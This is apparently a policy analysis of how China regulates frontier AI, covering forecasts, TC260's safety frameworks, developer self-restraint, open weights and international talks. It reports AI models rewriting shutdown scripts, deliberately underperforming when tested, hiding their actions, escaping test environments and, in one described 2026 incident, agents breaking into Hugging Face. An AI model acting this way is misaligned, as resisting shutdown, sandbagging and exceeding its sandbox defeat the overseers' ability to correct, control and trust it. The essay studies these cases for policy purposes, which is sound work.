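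- If experts and companies shape the rules, the main ideas in any binding frontier rule will appear in Chinese scholarship, draft standards or industry proposals at least a year earlier. Where companies object strongly, the final text will be softer than the draft. A major rule with no such history would refute this, and so would one that became stricter despite united opposition from industry.
- If the Party's hold on information is decisive, checks on political content will remain compulsory while limits on weapons misuse and loss of control remain voluntary, even after an accident. Regulators would refute this by blocking a model that gives acceptable political answers because it could help someone make a pathogen.

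China's response to an accident with no political content would be better evidence for choosing between these explanations than continued leniency, which is consistent with all of them. The scandal and late-information explanations both predict a forceful response, but only the late-information explanation predicts that the authorities will soon abandon much of it.

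## Is frontier AI too different for these cases to be a guide?

These forecasts assume that Chinese leaders will treat frontier AI roughly as they treated embryos, viruses and news feeds. There are good reasons to doubt it. No earlier technology in the record mattered as much to the rivalry with the United States, and none could have acted against its makers. Written out, the inference from past cases to AI has four premises:

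1. The Chinese authorities act early when a technology threatens the Party's control of information. With other dangers they usually wait for visible harm.
2. The causes of this behaviour are still at work.
3. Frontier AI is similar enough to the earlier technologies for the same causes to have the same effects.
4. The cases are numerous and independent enough to distinguish a pattern from a coincidence.

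If all four hold, China will probably set no binding limits on a model's ability to help with weapons, or to escape human control, until something goes badly wrong.

The claim about timing mostly fits the record, but the harm doesn't have to happen in China. The government suspended reactor approvals after an accident in Japan, and it grounded the Boeing 737 MAX after crashes in Indonesia and Ethiopia. An AI disaster in California might also prompt it to act.

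The causes also still seem to be in place. Xi is still in charge, the CAC still approves chatbots, and officials still depend on their superiors for promotion. Official doctrine has changed little. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, quotes Xi saying in 2014 that security is "a precondition of development" and sees the same idea in his July 2026 speech to the World AI Conference in Shanghai. But the doctrine calls for both security and development, and it doesn't settle which should give way when they conflict. Xi is also 73, so the assumption that these causes will persist is weaker for longer-range forecasts.

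Most of the disagreement is about whether frontier AI is similar enough. Five differences stand out.

### What a limit would cost

Heritable editing had no lawful market and no obvious military use, so China gave up little by banning it. Early limits on AI are less likely because AI is a national priority. According to openDemocracy's *Understanding China's pragmatic AI optimism*, Beijing hopes that AI and robotics will make up for the collapse in property prices, and more than 600 million Chinese people already use generative AI. The essay also describes a fear that a country which slows down will suffer for it, and traces this fear to China's defeats by industrialised powers in the nineteenth century.

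China also highly values gene editing other than heritable editing, which weakens the contrast with AI. In October 2026 the commerce ministry proposed export controls on 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI and five in biomedicine. According to Xinhua, the draft would prohibit the export of Chinese-owned platforms for making cell and gene therapies, as well as AI that writes and mutates malicious code. Gene therapy is therefore a better comparison for frontier AI than heritable editing. The comparison is not encouraging, because punishment in gene therapy came only after a child's death became public.

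AI gets more attention from China's leadership because it is a national priority, which helps explain why rules on chatbots came much faster than rules on experimental medical treatments. Where China fears unrest, it has also placed some obligations on companies that use AI. openDemocracy reports that labour arbitration authorities ruled in 2025 that companies must retrain or reassign workers before replacing them with AI.

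### Companies that the state needs

A court could jail He Jiankui without setting back Chinese science. Frontier models, by contrast, come from companies such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai. The leadership wants these companies to succeed, and the state funds them and buys from them, as Angela Zhang points out. Such companies also have a say in the rules. The commerce ministry said it had listened to the main companies' suggestions before publishing its draft export controls.

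Independent advice may also be harder to find on frontier AI than on gene editing. Few of the Chinese scientists who condemned He Jiankui had anything to gain from his work. In ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*, a July 2026 discussion among the newsletter's staff, one contributor worries that everyone with the expertise to brief the government on frontier AI also has a stake in the race.

But companies are easier to watch than a scientist working in secret. Another contributor writes that developers talk informally with regulators all the time and would probably mention a dangerous ability before release, for fear of a crackdown later. They have reason to be afraid after what happened to Ant Group, which regulators also forced to restructure, according to The Diplomat's *Is China Waking Up to the Dangers of AI?* (2024).

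This difference makes severe punishment less likely, but it gives officials a better chance of hearing about a danger early. It also favours private deals over published rules. Irene Zhang, a third ChinaTalk contributor, expects most bargaining over frontier abilities to happen in private. If she is right, outsiders could miss a real limit.

### Rivalry and chip controls

He Jiankui's experiment appalled scientists in China and abroad, and no government stood to gain from copying it. AI is different because China and the United States each fear what the other will do with a lead. Sihao Huang, a policy fellow at the research organisation RAND, called this a prisoner's dilemma on the 80,000 Hours podcast in 2024. Both countries would be better off if both were careful, but each is tempted to rush because it cannot trust the other to hold back.

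American controls on chip exports are the most concrete part of this rivalry. In October 2022 Washington restricted China's access to advanced chips for training large models. Singer and Sheehan write that the effect was modest, because Chinese companies had stockpiled chips and Nvidia designed new ones that complied with the limits. But nobody knew this at the time, and the controls seemed to threaten the survival of Chinese AI. This fear was one of the reasons the CAC softened its draft rules on chatbots in summer 2023.

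It is hard to tell how much of the softening the chip controls caused, because the shock of ChatGPT, a weak economy and company lobbying contributed too. The CAC also finished its deepfake rules in November 2022, a month after the controls began. Zeng (2025), in *ChatGPT as a security threat*, finds that ChatGPT's success made China anxious about falling behind and about the regime's security, and that China regulated generative AI in response. The rivalry's most likely effect was to loosen the demands on accuracy and training data, since the political demands hardly changed.

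Chip controls are meant to slow Chinese AI, but they may also encourage companies to publish their model weights, the kind of release that is hardest to control. Webster notes that Chinese start-ups with few chips struggle to serve their users while training the next model. If they publish the weights, other people can run the model on their own hardware, and the start-ups still get attention from investors and recruits.

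The controls do slow Chinese developers down. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) reports that Chinese models, including Z.ai's GLM-5.5, are being delayed by new American limits on the use of overseas data centres and by measures OpenAI and Anthropic have taken to stop rivals training on their models' outputs. If Chinese developers are further behind, Beijing can watch American companies run into the dangers first. But Chinese leaders have tended to regulate AI least when they felt behind. Huang credits the controls with letting the United States slow down and regulate without worrying that China was about to catch up, but the same gap gives China a reason to speed up and regulate less.

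Rivalry can also lead to tighter rules, though mainly on who receives the technology. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft export controls would cover deploying restricted models abroad but not access through websites and apps. The controls would not limit what a company may build at home.

### Models that nobody can recall

The Biosecurity Law lets officials license a laboratory, inspect it and order it to destroy its microbes. They could license an AI developer in much the same way. But laboratories try to contain pathogens, while many Chinese developers deliberately publish their models' weights. Once the weights are public, no regulator can retrieve every copy. The draft export controls reflect this limit by leaving out technology that is already public.

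A downloaded model can also lack protections that its developer provides online. In November 2026 Concordia AI, a safety organisation in Beijing, reported on tests in which a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script. According to *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), this happened 40 per cent of the time without the provider's guardrails and 12 per cent of the time with its filters on. People who run the model privately have to add filters themselves and may not want to.

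Officials can still control a model's release. DeepSeek and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, have registered to publish models openly and license them abroad, according to *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026). Webster is sure that Beijing could stop any Chinese company from publishing weights. He concludes that officials did not see an unacceptable risk in recent open models such as DeepSeek V4 and Moonshot's Kimi K3.

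That conclusion holds only if officials knew what the models could do. One ChinaTalk contributor thinks the government does not monitor new models for cyber or biological abilities. If so, the lack of a ban is weak evidence of how much risk Beijing would knowingly accept.

Nobody can undo the release of an open-weight model, so China's habit of acting after a scandal would work much worse for these models than it did for embryo editing. That gives leaders a reason to act earlier, but only if they recognize the problem in advance. *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models* (Shen, 2026) reported in July that policy analysts thought a regulatory shift might be close. Webster doubts that fear of dissidents would cause one, because China already identifies and monitors people who try to reach a large audience online. He considers cyberattacks on Chinese interests a more plausible trigger.

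People who know the record well still disagree about what would happen. The ChinaTalk staff imagined a Chinese model as good at hacking as Anthropic's Claude Mythos. Three of them put the chance that its developer would simply release it at 20, 35 and 45 per cent. They thought it at least as likely that ministries and trusted companies would get access first. Irene Zhang thought the most likely outcome, at 45 per cent, was that the state would keep the model secret. In all of these scenarios the company has already trained the model, so even the strict ones restrict access to a dangerous ability rather than prevent its development.

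### A danger to the Party itself

SARS and COVID-19 damaged the Party's reputation but could not have taken power from it, whereas an AI system that escaped human control might. If China's leaders came to believe this, they would have the same motive to act early that they had with deepfakes and chatbots. Of the differences between frontier AI and the earlier cases, this one could do the most to overturn the pessimistic forecast.

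There is some evidence that Chinese leaders are starting to take the risk of losing control of AI seriously. DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of expert comments on Xi's speech in Shanghai, describes the speech as his first known reference to loss of control specifically from AI. But the collection also expresses doubt that Chinese leaders are worried about AI systems with the wrong goals. "Controllability" in Chinese policy can also mean political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology.

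The commerce ministry's explanation of its export controls illustrates this ambiguity. The ministry says that restricting tools for writing malware will help keep AI under human control, but the danger it describes is hostile people getting the tools. A *Wall Street Journal* report excerpted in Slashdot's *China Is Worried AI Threatens Party Rule* describes a more familiar fear, that chatbots will lead people to question the Party. The remedies it lists are filtered training data and an ideological test.

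Even a sincere fear of losing control might not produce the limits that safety researchers want. The leadership could restrict the most capable models to the security services. That would make misuse by criminals less likely, but it would not make the models easier to control, and fewer outsiders could spot a problem.

### How much can so few cases prove?

The cases in the record are famous mostly because something went wrong. When a regulator quietly stops a dangerous project, there is no scandal to study. For example, the health ministry's swift ban in 2003 on transferring genetic material between eggs is little known outside the specialist literature. Famous cases may therefore make Chinese regulators look slower than they are. Censorship creates the opposite bias, because it hides some failures entirely.

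The cases are not independent of each other either. Xi has led the Party since November 2012, so the responses to gene editing, COVID-19, recommendation algorithms and chatbots all came under the same leader. Officials also copy earlier measures, such as the penalties in the Biosecurity Law and the algorithm registry.

A calculation shows how much this matters. The numbers are purely illustrative. Take the claim "China imposes binding limits on dangerous AI abilities before a serious accident at home", and start by giving it a probability of 30 per cent, or odds of 3 to 7. Now suppose that each of three past cases is half as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. Under Bayes' rule, each independent case halves the odds:

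3/7 × 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 3/56

Odds of 3 to 56 are a probability of 3/59, or about 5 per cent. If the three cases count as one observation, the odds halve once, to 3 to 14, and the probability is 3/17, or about 18 per cent. The table shows some variations.

| Assumption about the evidence | Resulting probability |
|---|---|
| No cases at all | 30% |
| Three cases that amount to one observation | 18% |
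| Three cases that amount to two observations | 10% |
| Three independent cases | 5% |
| Three independent cases, each four-fifths as likely if the claim is true | 18% |
| One observation against the claim, and one case twice as likely if the claim is true | 30% |

The fifth row allows for a sample skewed towards famous cases, which might look bad whether or not the claim is true. Each case is then weaker evidence, and three together count for no more than one did before. The last row shows how much a single counterexample could matter. The 2011 suspension of reactor approvals may be one, because it was costly and came before any serious nuclear accident in China.

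The three cases share a leader, but they could still count separately if Xi and his officials considered each technology afresh. If they copied an earlier response, or if all three decisions reflected the same passing political mood, the later cases add little. The record contains some of each, so a figure between 5 and 18 per cent is reasonable if one accepts the other assumptions. Those assumptions are guesses, and the starting figure of 30 per cent affects the result as much as the cases do.

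### Which lessons carry over

People who still find the record useful can reply that continuity under one leader is an advantage, because this leadership's past decisions are better evidence of what it will do than another government's decisions.

They can also point out that the record already includes AI. The rules on chatbots apply to many of the same companies, and sometimes the same models, that a frontier rule would cover. The CAC has also reused what it learned from regulating algorithms. This is a strong reply about how China would regulate frontier AI. It is less helpful about when China would act, because the CAC moved early on chatbots largely due to their political content.

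A third reply is that most of the differences strengthen the pessimistic forecast. If China took almost seven years to complete its rules on experimental treatments, restraining an industry it is counting on for growth should be even harder. I find this persuasive about costly limits on training, but cheaper measures, such as testing a model before its weights are published, could come much sooner.

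The lessons about institutions and enforcement habits are the most likely to apply to frontier AI. The October 2026 export controls are a useful check because the commerce ministry announced them with the science ministry and the CAC did not lead, yet the approach was familiar. Exporters had to register certain transfers immediately, while the rules were still a draft. The commerce ministry consulted large companies, promised automatic licences for activities it wanted to encourage, including open-source releases, and kept the power to refuse others. Any future limits on frontier models will probably also rely on registration, technical standards and approval before release, with occasional enforcement campaigns.

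The record is a much poorer guide to how much economic loss China would accept for safety. The reactor and railway suspensions came under Xi's predecessor, Hu Jintao, when the economy was growing quickly. Xi closed most of the tutoring industry during a recovery, and for reasons that had little to do with safety. His "zero-COVID" lockdowns cost the economy far more, but they responded to a disease that was already killing people. None of these cases required China's leaders to risk falling further behind the United States in a technology they considered vital.

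## How far has China gone in constraining frontier AI?

As of December 2026, no binding Chinese rule restricted the training or internal use of a model because it might escape human control or help someone build a weapon. But the authorities have described both dangers in growing detail since 2024, and Xi has called for AI to stay under human control. In November 2026, an official promised safety standards covering the whole life of an AI system. Several large developers have also begun to test or limit their own models, although no published rule required this.

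### Three versions of one framework

Every September since 2024, the standards committee TC260 has published a version of its AI Safety Governance Framework under the CAC's guidance. Each version sets out risks, technical remedies and advice for developers, users and officials. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* compares the first version to a "declaration" of goals. TC260 released version 3.0 on 14 September 2026, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026).

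| Version | Loss of control | Open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (2024) | A future AI might acquire resources, copy itself, become self-aware and try to seize control | Flaws in one model can pass to others built on it |
| 2.0 (2025) | A sudden leap in intelligence might come first; people should keep the final decision and have a way to cut the system off | Criminals could more easily train malicious models |
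| 3.0 (2026) | Some models have already resisted shutdown, deceived testers and broken out of test environments | Users can remove the safeguards, and nobody can repair every copy |

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024) listed uncontrollable AI last among its ethical risks, and the closest thing it had to a remedy was a line about emergency controls for systems in key sectors. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) describes cases that have already happened. Some models that were ordered to shut down rewrote or disabled the shutdown script to finish a task. Others recognised that they were being tested and deliberately did worse, or hid what they had done. Another model broke out of its test environment and attacked real systems to improve its score. TC260 attributes these cases to industry reports and names no developer, but the last one resembles the July 2026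 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

The drafters conclude that such behaviour makes it harder for people to interrupt a model, and harder to trust safety tests. They also write that AI is beginning to improve itself, and that its development might exceed people's ability to foresee and control it. In 2024 TC260 promised timely action on risks to national security, the public interest and people's rights. By 2026 the promise also covered risks to human survival. TC260 still calls promoting innovation the first priority.

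TC260 has covered weapons since version 1.0, which warned that AI could help non-experts design or obtain nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and advised developers to keep sensitive data about them out of training. Version 2.0 added that terrorists might obtain such knowledge through retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model looks up outside documents before it answers. Removing sensitive data from training does not stop a model from retrieving it later. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) calls this version perhaps the Chinese government's most detailed acknowledgement that AI training takes in knowledge with military uses. Version 3.0 gives cyberattacks much more space than version 1.0 did, including attacks that an agent starts by itself while pursuing a legitimate task.

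Versions 1.0 and 3.0 both list foreign export controls among the safety risks of AI, because such controls could cut off China's supply of chips and software. This again shows how broad the word *anquan* is.

### A yardstick without a penalty

None of the three versions is binding. But Wen Yuheng, who teaches AI law in Beijing, told state television that companies have a reason to follow version 3.0, because regulators can use it as a yardstick when supervising them. He added that following it would win users' trust (interview reprinted in 华侨网, *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！*, 2026).

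The pressure this creates depends on whether anyone checks compliance. CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026) quotes officials from two bodies that helped write version 3.0. Li Yangchun describes a system in which companies assess themselves, third parties verify the results and regulators carry out spot checks. But Wang Zhiwei, who works at a technical centre under the CAC, says China still lacks regular professional testing for poisoned training data, backdoors in open-source components and weak model guardrails. Without regular tests of the guardrails meant to prevent weapons misuse, officials can hardly measure a company against that part of the framework.

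TC260's follow-up to the earlier versions is a better reason to take the framework seriously. Only four months after releasing version 1.0, TC260 published a draft plan of the standards needed to carry it out, and the rules on labelling AI content came out of that work. Ten days after version 2.0 appeared, TC260 invited organisations to help draft a formal standard for grading risks. Sheehan and Singer expect China to turn this sort of guidance into binding standards and regulation much faster than the United States would. They also think TC260 wrote the framework mainly for a Chinese audience, since it launched version 2.0 at a domestic event rather than at the UN General Assembly a week later. An industry vice-minister said China had nearly 200 key AI standards of all kinds by August 2026, according to Xinhua's *China has formulated nearly 200 key standards for AI sector* (2026).

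However, no binding Chinese rule has adopted the most ambitious proposal in the 2024 version. TC260 suggested registering AI systems once their computing power and reasoning ability passed a certain threshold, and requiring developers to protect them from the design stage onwards. Labels on AI-generated pictures cost companies little and help the CAC police content, whereas a register of the most capable models would have let officials see what laboratories were developing before release.

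### Instructions to officials, advice to companies

Xi told a Politburo study session in April 2025 that AI brings unprecedented risks as well as opportunities. He asked for laws and for systems to monitor the technology, give early warning and respond to emergencies. Version 3.0 repeats almost the same list in its principle on preventing loss of control.

The Central Committee and the State Council had already issued a revised national emergency plan in February 2025. Brian Tse, the founder of Concordia AI, pointed out in *Time* that the plan lists AI safety alongside pandemics and cyberattacks. It tells government bodies to prepare, but it does not oblige developers to test their models or report near misses. Chinese emergency planning has four phases: prevention, warning, response and recovery. *Emergency response measures for catastrophic AI risk* found that concrete mechanisms for preventing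 AI emergencies and warning of them were still being developed. Those two phases matter most for a model that can copy itself, because a response may come too late.

In July 2026 Xi told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that AI should "always remain under human control", according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). Sun Xiaobo, the foreign ministry official responsible for AI, said in August that China was speeding up research into broader legislation.

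The guidance on AI agents that the CAC and other bodies issued in May 2026 comes closest to a rule on loss of control. Agents carry out tasks such as running code or using other software, with much less supervision than a chatbot. The guidance lists "operational loss of control" as a risk. Under the guidance, developers should get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from an agent's improper behaviour, and users should keep the final say over its decisions. These demands are sensible for an office assistant that might delete the wrong files, but less suited to a system that conceals what it is doing, because users can only overrule decisions they know about.

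The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute under the industry ministry, has run a safety benchmark for Chinese models since 2024. Developers can use it to compare models, but they do not need a particular score to release one.

In November 2026 Wang Ruomeng of China's planning commission, the NDRC, promised safety standards and ethical norms for the whole life cycle of AI. Caixin reports that she also wants faster legislation on data, computing power, algorithms and important uses of AI, alongside the comprehensive AI law. AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026), a summary of press coverage, found no timetable for any of this. The term "life cycle" is promising because it could include training and internal use, which the chatbot rules leave out. But the standards committee TC260 was already using the term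 in 2024, so it may not signal a change in policy.

| Measure | Whom it addresses | Does it bind? | What happens on a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Governance Framework | Developers, users and officials | No | Nothing directly, though regulators may hold it against a company |
| Emergency plan of 2025 | Government bodies | Within the government | Discipline for officials; no penalty for developers |
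| Xi's remarks of 2025 and 2026 | Officials | Politically | Officials risk their careers if they openly defy them |
| Guidance on AI agents, May 2026 | Developers and users of agents | Not as a departmental rule | Officials would need to find a breach of another law |
| Safety benchmark | Developers | No | A poor score |
| AI clause in the Cybersecurity Law | The state, which must strengthen risk monitoring and supervision | Yes, but it gives developers no specific duty | No penalty of its own |
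| AI law and life-cycle standards | Not yet settled | Not yet in existence | Not yet settled |

### Developers move first

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies pledged to set up safety teams, have testers attack their models before release and be more open about what the models can do. The pledge was voluntary and carried no penalty for breaking it. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) cites an analysis of 857 model releases between 2021 and mid-September 2026, in which only 3.6 per cent, or about 31, came with a safety report from the developer. The count is a little harsh because it includes years when few developers anywhere published such reports, but it suggests that the pledge changed little at first.

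Research institutes were ahead of the companies. In July 2025 the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a framework for managing frontier risks. It sets "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" that a model should never cross. More recently, a Shanghai safety laboratory with ties to Fudan University tested five leading open-weight models. According to Thorbecke, it found that the basic components of losing human control were already present and measurable.

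Thorbecke sees a change in Chinese AI companies in the autumn of 2026. Tencent published an 81-page report on its Hy4 model that included outside tests for frontier risks, a first for a major Chinese AI company. DeepSeek paid a third party to assess whether its V4 Pro could escape human control. Z.ai carried out security reviews before releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 in stages. Alibaba added guardrails to its latest flagship model and kept the more powerful version closed.

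Moonshot took the most unusual step. On 23 October 2026 it released Kimi K3.1 Pro after removing cyberattack material from the training data. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) gives the results on a hacking test:

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| The previous model | 33% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro before the cut | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81% |

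The removal therefore cancelled about a sixth of the improvement over the previous model, so the public still received a model far better at hacking than its predecessor. Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, twelve days after the release, according to Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026).

The method makes sense for a model that anyone can download and run without the developer's filters. Users can often undo a model's training to refuse certain requests, but teaching it a skill it never learned takes data and expertise. TC260 had recommended the same technique for nuclear, biological and chemical weapons in 2024. The technique is harder to apply to hacking, because learning to write good software also involves learning how software breaks. The score of 81 per cent suggests that much of the ability survived.

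Moonshot had reason to be careful because in August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute found that the company's earlier model, Kimi K3, could get around the limits of a test environment.

It is difficult to say why the companies changed. Thorbecke points to debates abroad and growing pressure at home. Angela Zhang's argument about the signalling power of Chinese law suggests that companies expecting an AI law may want to show they can regulate themselves. Regulators may also have privately asked them to change. As far as the public can tell, all of these steps are voluntary, and a company that falls behind a rival could drop them. They are still real limits, since Moonshot knowingly released a weaker product in a very competitive market.

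### Open weights stay open

The government has so far encouraged developers to publish their weights. On 31 July 2026 an NDRC spokesman praised new open models from DeepSeek and Moonshot and said people around the world had downloaded Chinese models more than 10 billion times. He also promised to speed up the AI law, according to TMTPost (2026).

That popularity means Chinese decisions have effects far outside China. In August, seven of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, were Chinese and open-weight, according to a Mozilla report cited in Hall's *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*. Computer scientist Ion Stoica tells Hall that once capable models are freely available, restricting American developers is unlikely to keep similar abilities from malicious users. By the same logic, a Chinese limit on what developers may publish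 would protect the rest of the world more than most limits on chatbots inside China would.

The framework gives more weight to the risks of open models than it used to. Sheehan and Singer describe version 2.0 as the first authoritative Chinese discussion of them, but they were unsatisfied with its remedy, which was to better assess flaws that spread between models. Version 3.0 acknowledges that users can remove open models' safeguards. But it also criticises closed models, because one company sets their safety rules, outsiders cannot easily audit them and users cannot adjust them. Wen's interviewer mentioned that version 3.0 sets red lines for people who download and use open models. Such red lines apply to users after a model is released, when officials have the least control, and a criminal abroad has no reason to follow a voluntary Chinese guideline.

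### How officials reacted to American models

Chinese officials have treated the strongest American models mostly as a foreign threat. The Straits Times reports that on 13 September 2026 the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, wrote that models such as Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber could endanger China's critical information infrastructure. He called for a comprehensive strengthening of AI security. This worry may make him want better defences, but it may also make him want Chinese models that are just as capable.

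The same month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for frontier AI development to slow worldwide and said this would need China's cooperation. An analyst at the research firm Omdia said in The News International's *Does China agree with US AI safety fears?* (2026) that Beijing was "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by American companies, because it regards AI as a "core sovereignty capability". The foreign ministry had called the idea of a slowdown fearmongering, yet TC260 published its own warnings about AI escaping control at almost the same time. Chinese officials could consistently hold both positions if they accept that the risk is real but distrust the people proposing a slowdown.

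The break-in at Hugging Face also gave Beijing an argument for open models. American commercial models refused to analyse some of the malicious code, so Hugging Face's investigators used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.ai. Wang Ruomeng was probably alluding to this in November when she said that a Chinese model had helped deal with an international security incident. In remarks carried by Sina Finance (2026), she argued that no company, industry or country can solve AI safety alone, and called for countries to share warnings and coordinate their responses.

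### How high a priority is loss of control?

Some Chinese experts see a change in official thinking. Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai AI Laboratory wrote on the CAC's website that the core aim had moved from simply preventing risks to keeping the technology under human control. He called this a "major leap", according to China Daily. Another commentary on the same website said the principle on loss of control was meant to guard against threats to human survival.

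There is good evidence against reading too much into this. Concordia AI's newsletter, AI Safety in China, reported around the end of 2025 that a major state-affiliated think tank had ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority. The think tank accepted that very advanced AI could escape control but thought this unlikely in the near term. It also tested coding models and found that most lacked adequate safeguards against misuse for cyberattacks. The government's white paper on arms control discussed AI in connection with dual-use chemicals but left out cyberattacks and the other kinds of weapons AI might help people build.

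The ranking may already be out of date, because it rested on a judgement about likelihood and most of 2026's incidents came afterwards. When TC260 wrote version 3.0, it could describe models resisting shutdown as something that had already happened. But the ranking is still a useful guide to how such institutions reason. A low probability was enough for a potentially irreversible danger to be ranked lower, whereas a safety engineer would also weigh how bad the outcome could be.

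Spending and enforcement would show China's priorities better than any document. Enforcement has fairly clearly focused on content. The CAC's 2026 campaigns removed millions of items, while no public case shows a regulator blocking a model for dangerous abilities. Sheehan and Singer concluded in October 2025 that China weighed the opportunities of development more heavily than the risks "in both rhetoric and practice", though the rhetoric has since changed more than the practice.

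### Measured against Europe and California

China's rules for chatbots are as strict as its reputation suggests. But it lacks binding duties that the European Union and California both impose to address the dangers specific to frontier AI.

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. Its provider must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. Publishing the weights does not remove these duties. A Chinese company that offers such a model in the EU therefore has duties there that it does not have in China.

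California's SB 53 relies more on disclosure. The largest developers must follow their published safety plans and send California summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The law also protects employees who report dangers.

| | China | European Union | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before release | Yes, for chatbots that can shape public opinion | No | No |
| Assessment of weapons misuse and loss of control | Voluntary | Required for models with systemic risk | Required under the developer's own published plan |
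| Reporting of dangerous model behaviour | No specific duty | Serious incidents | Critical incidents, normally within 15 days |
| Models used only inside a company | Outside the chatbot rules | Largely outside | Partly covered |
| Largest fine for breaking these duties | None in the chatbot rules, though other laws may apply | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation |

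The Western rules are slightly weaker than they look in this comparison. Neither the EU nor California limits how capable a model may be, and a fine of $1 million means little to a company worth hundreds of billions. Chinese regulators can also stop a launch or order an app off the market without going to court. If they decided that a model was too dangerous, they could probably act faster than the European Commission. But China has no public rule requiring developers to look for such dangers and report them to regulators.

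### The forecasts so far

The forecast based on the Party's hold on information has been the most accurate. China still requires checks on political content but leaves limits on weapons misuse and loss of control voluntary. It has not yet had a serious AI accident, which would be the hardest test of this forecast. The late-information forecast cannot be judged until one happens.

The scandal-based forecast also fits so far, and the break-in at Hugging Face is a small test of how much a foreign incident affects Chinese policy. Version 3.0 described a very similar escape within two months of the break-in, and the NDRC promised its life-cycle standards within four. After Fukushima, the State Council suspended reactor approvals in five days. The response to the Hugging Face incident placed no burden on Chinese developers, though a weaker response was reasonable because the incident killed nobody.

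The forecasts about confidence and growth are harder to score. Chinese developers were still short of chips and the economy was weak, which should have meant loose rules, and the rules on frontier development did stay loose. The forecast about experts and companies can be tested when the AI law appears. TC260's framework has included the idea of a register of the most capable models since 2024. If the law includes one, the final wording will show how far companies managed to soften the idea.

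Chinese companies have restrained their own models before any rule required it, which none of the five forecasts predicted. All five described companies as targets of regulation or as lobbyists against it. Moonshot decided to remove hacking material, Alibaba decided to keep its best model closed, and Z.ai decided to release weights in stages. These steps are modest, but they affect parts of development and release that the government has so far not regulated.

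## What kind of international coordination on AI does China accept?

China has signed voluntary declarations on AI, backed UN processes, proposed an international organisation and agreed to set up a channel with the United States for AI incidents. As of early December 2026, it had not agreed with any other government to limit which models Chinese companies may train or release. The Trump administration was not asking for such a limit.

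| Date | Event | China's part | Does it restrict China? |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Global AI Governance Initiative | Issued it | No |
| November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | Signed | No |
| May 2024 | Talks with the United States in Geneva | Attended | No |
| May 2024 | Seoul ministerial statement on AI risk thresholds | Attended the summit, did not sign | Not applicable |
| September 2024 | Seoul blueprint on military AI | Did not endorse | Not applicable |
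| November 2024 | Biden–Xi statement on nuclear weapons | Agreed | Yes, but nobody checks |
| July 2025 | Action plan and world AI cooperation organisation | Proposed both | No |
| September 2026 | AI dialogue and incident channel with the United States | Agreed | Only to communicate, on terms not yet public |
| November 2026 | Human involvement in military decisions | Agreed, according to American officials | Terms not published |

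### Declarations and one round of talks

Xi launched the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023 at a Beijing forum on China's overseas infrastructure programme. In the initiative, China supported UN discussions on an international body to govern AI, and objected to "exclusive groups" that keep other countries from developing AI and to "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt supply chains. The second objection plainly referred to the chip controls Washington had imposed a year earlier, so China was linking safety to access to technology from the start.

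Two weeks later, a Chinese vice-minister attended the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park in England. China, the United States and more than two dozen other governments signed the summit's declaration, agreeing that many AI risks are international and call for cooperation. On the second day, a smaller group of governments backed plans for testing models before release, but China was not among them.

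At a follow-up summit in Seoul in May 2024, 27 countries and the EU signed a more specific text. They said they would work on thresholds for severe AI risks, such as a model that helps someone make a chemical weapon or evades human oversight. China took part in the summit but did not sign. At the Paris summit in February 2025, it signed a much vaguer statement, which the United States and Britain rejected.

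The American and Chinese governments held their first talks devoted to AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Biden and Xi had agreed to the talks in California in November 2023. The Americans sent technology and security specialists from the White House and the State Department. The head of the Chinese foreign ministry's North American department led a team that included officials from the CAC and the planning commission. The Americans raised the misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions on their AI industry.

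The two governments never held a second round of talks under Biden. Washington wanted to discuss technical risks and would not negotiate over chip controls, which Beijing saw as part of the same subject. The American election then left little time to try again.

### Nuclear weapons and other military uses

Biden and Xi went further in Lima on 16 November 2024, when they affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments recorded the statement in their accounts of the meeting. It did not cover AI that analyses warnings of an attack or recommends targets, and it included no way to check compliance. China probably gave up little by agreeing, because a leadership that controls its armed forces so tightly is unlikely to want a machine to decide on a launch.

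China has been less willing to join broader texts on military AI. It endorsed a short call to action at a conference on the subject in The Hague in February 2023, but it did not join an American declaration that more than 50 countries joined. In September 2024, about 60 countries endorsed a more detailed blueprint in Seoul, which included human control over nuclear weapons. China declined, though Xi accepted a similar principle on nuclear weapons in Lima two months later. When the conference met again in Spain in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries present signed its declaration, but China and the United States both refused.

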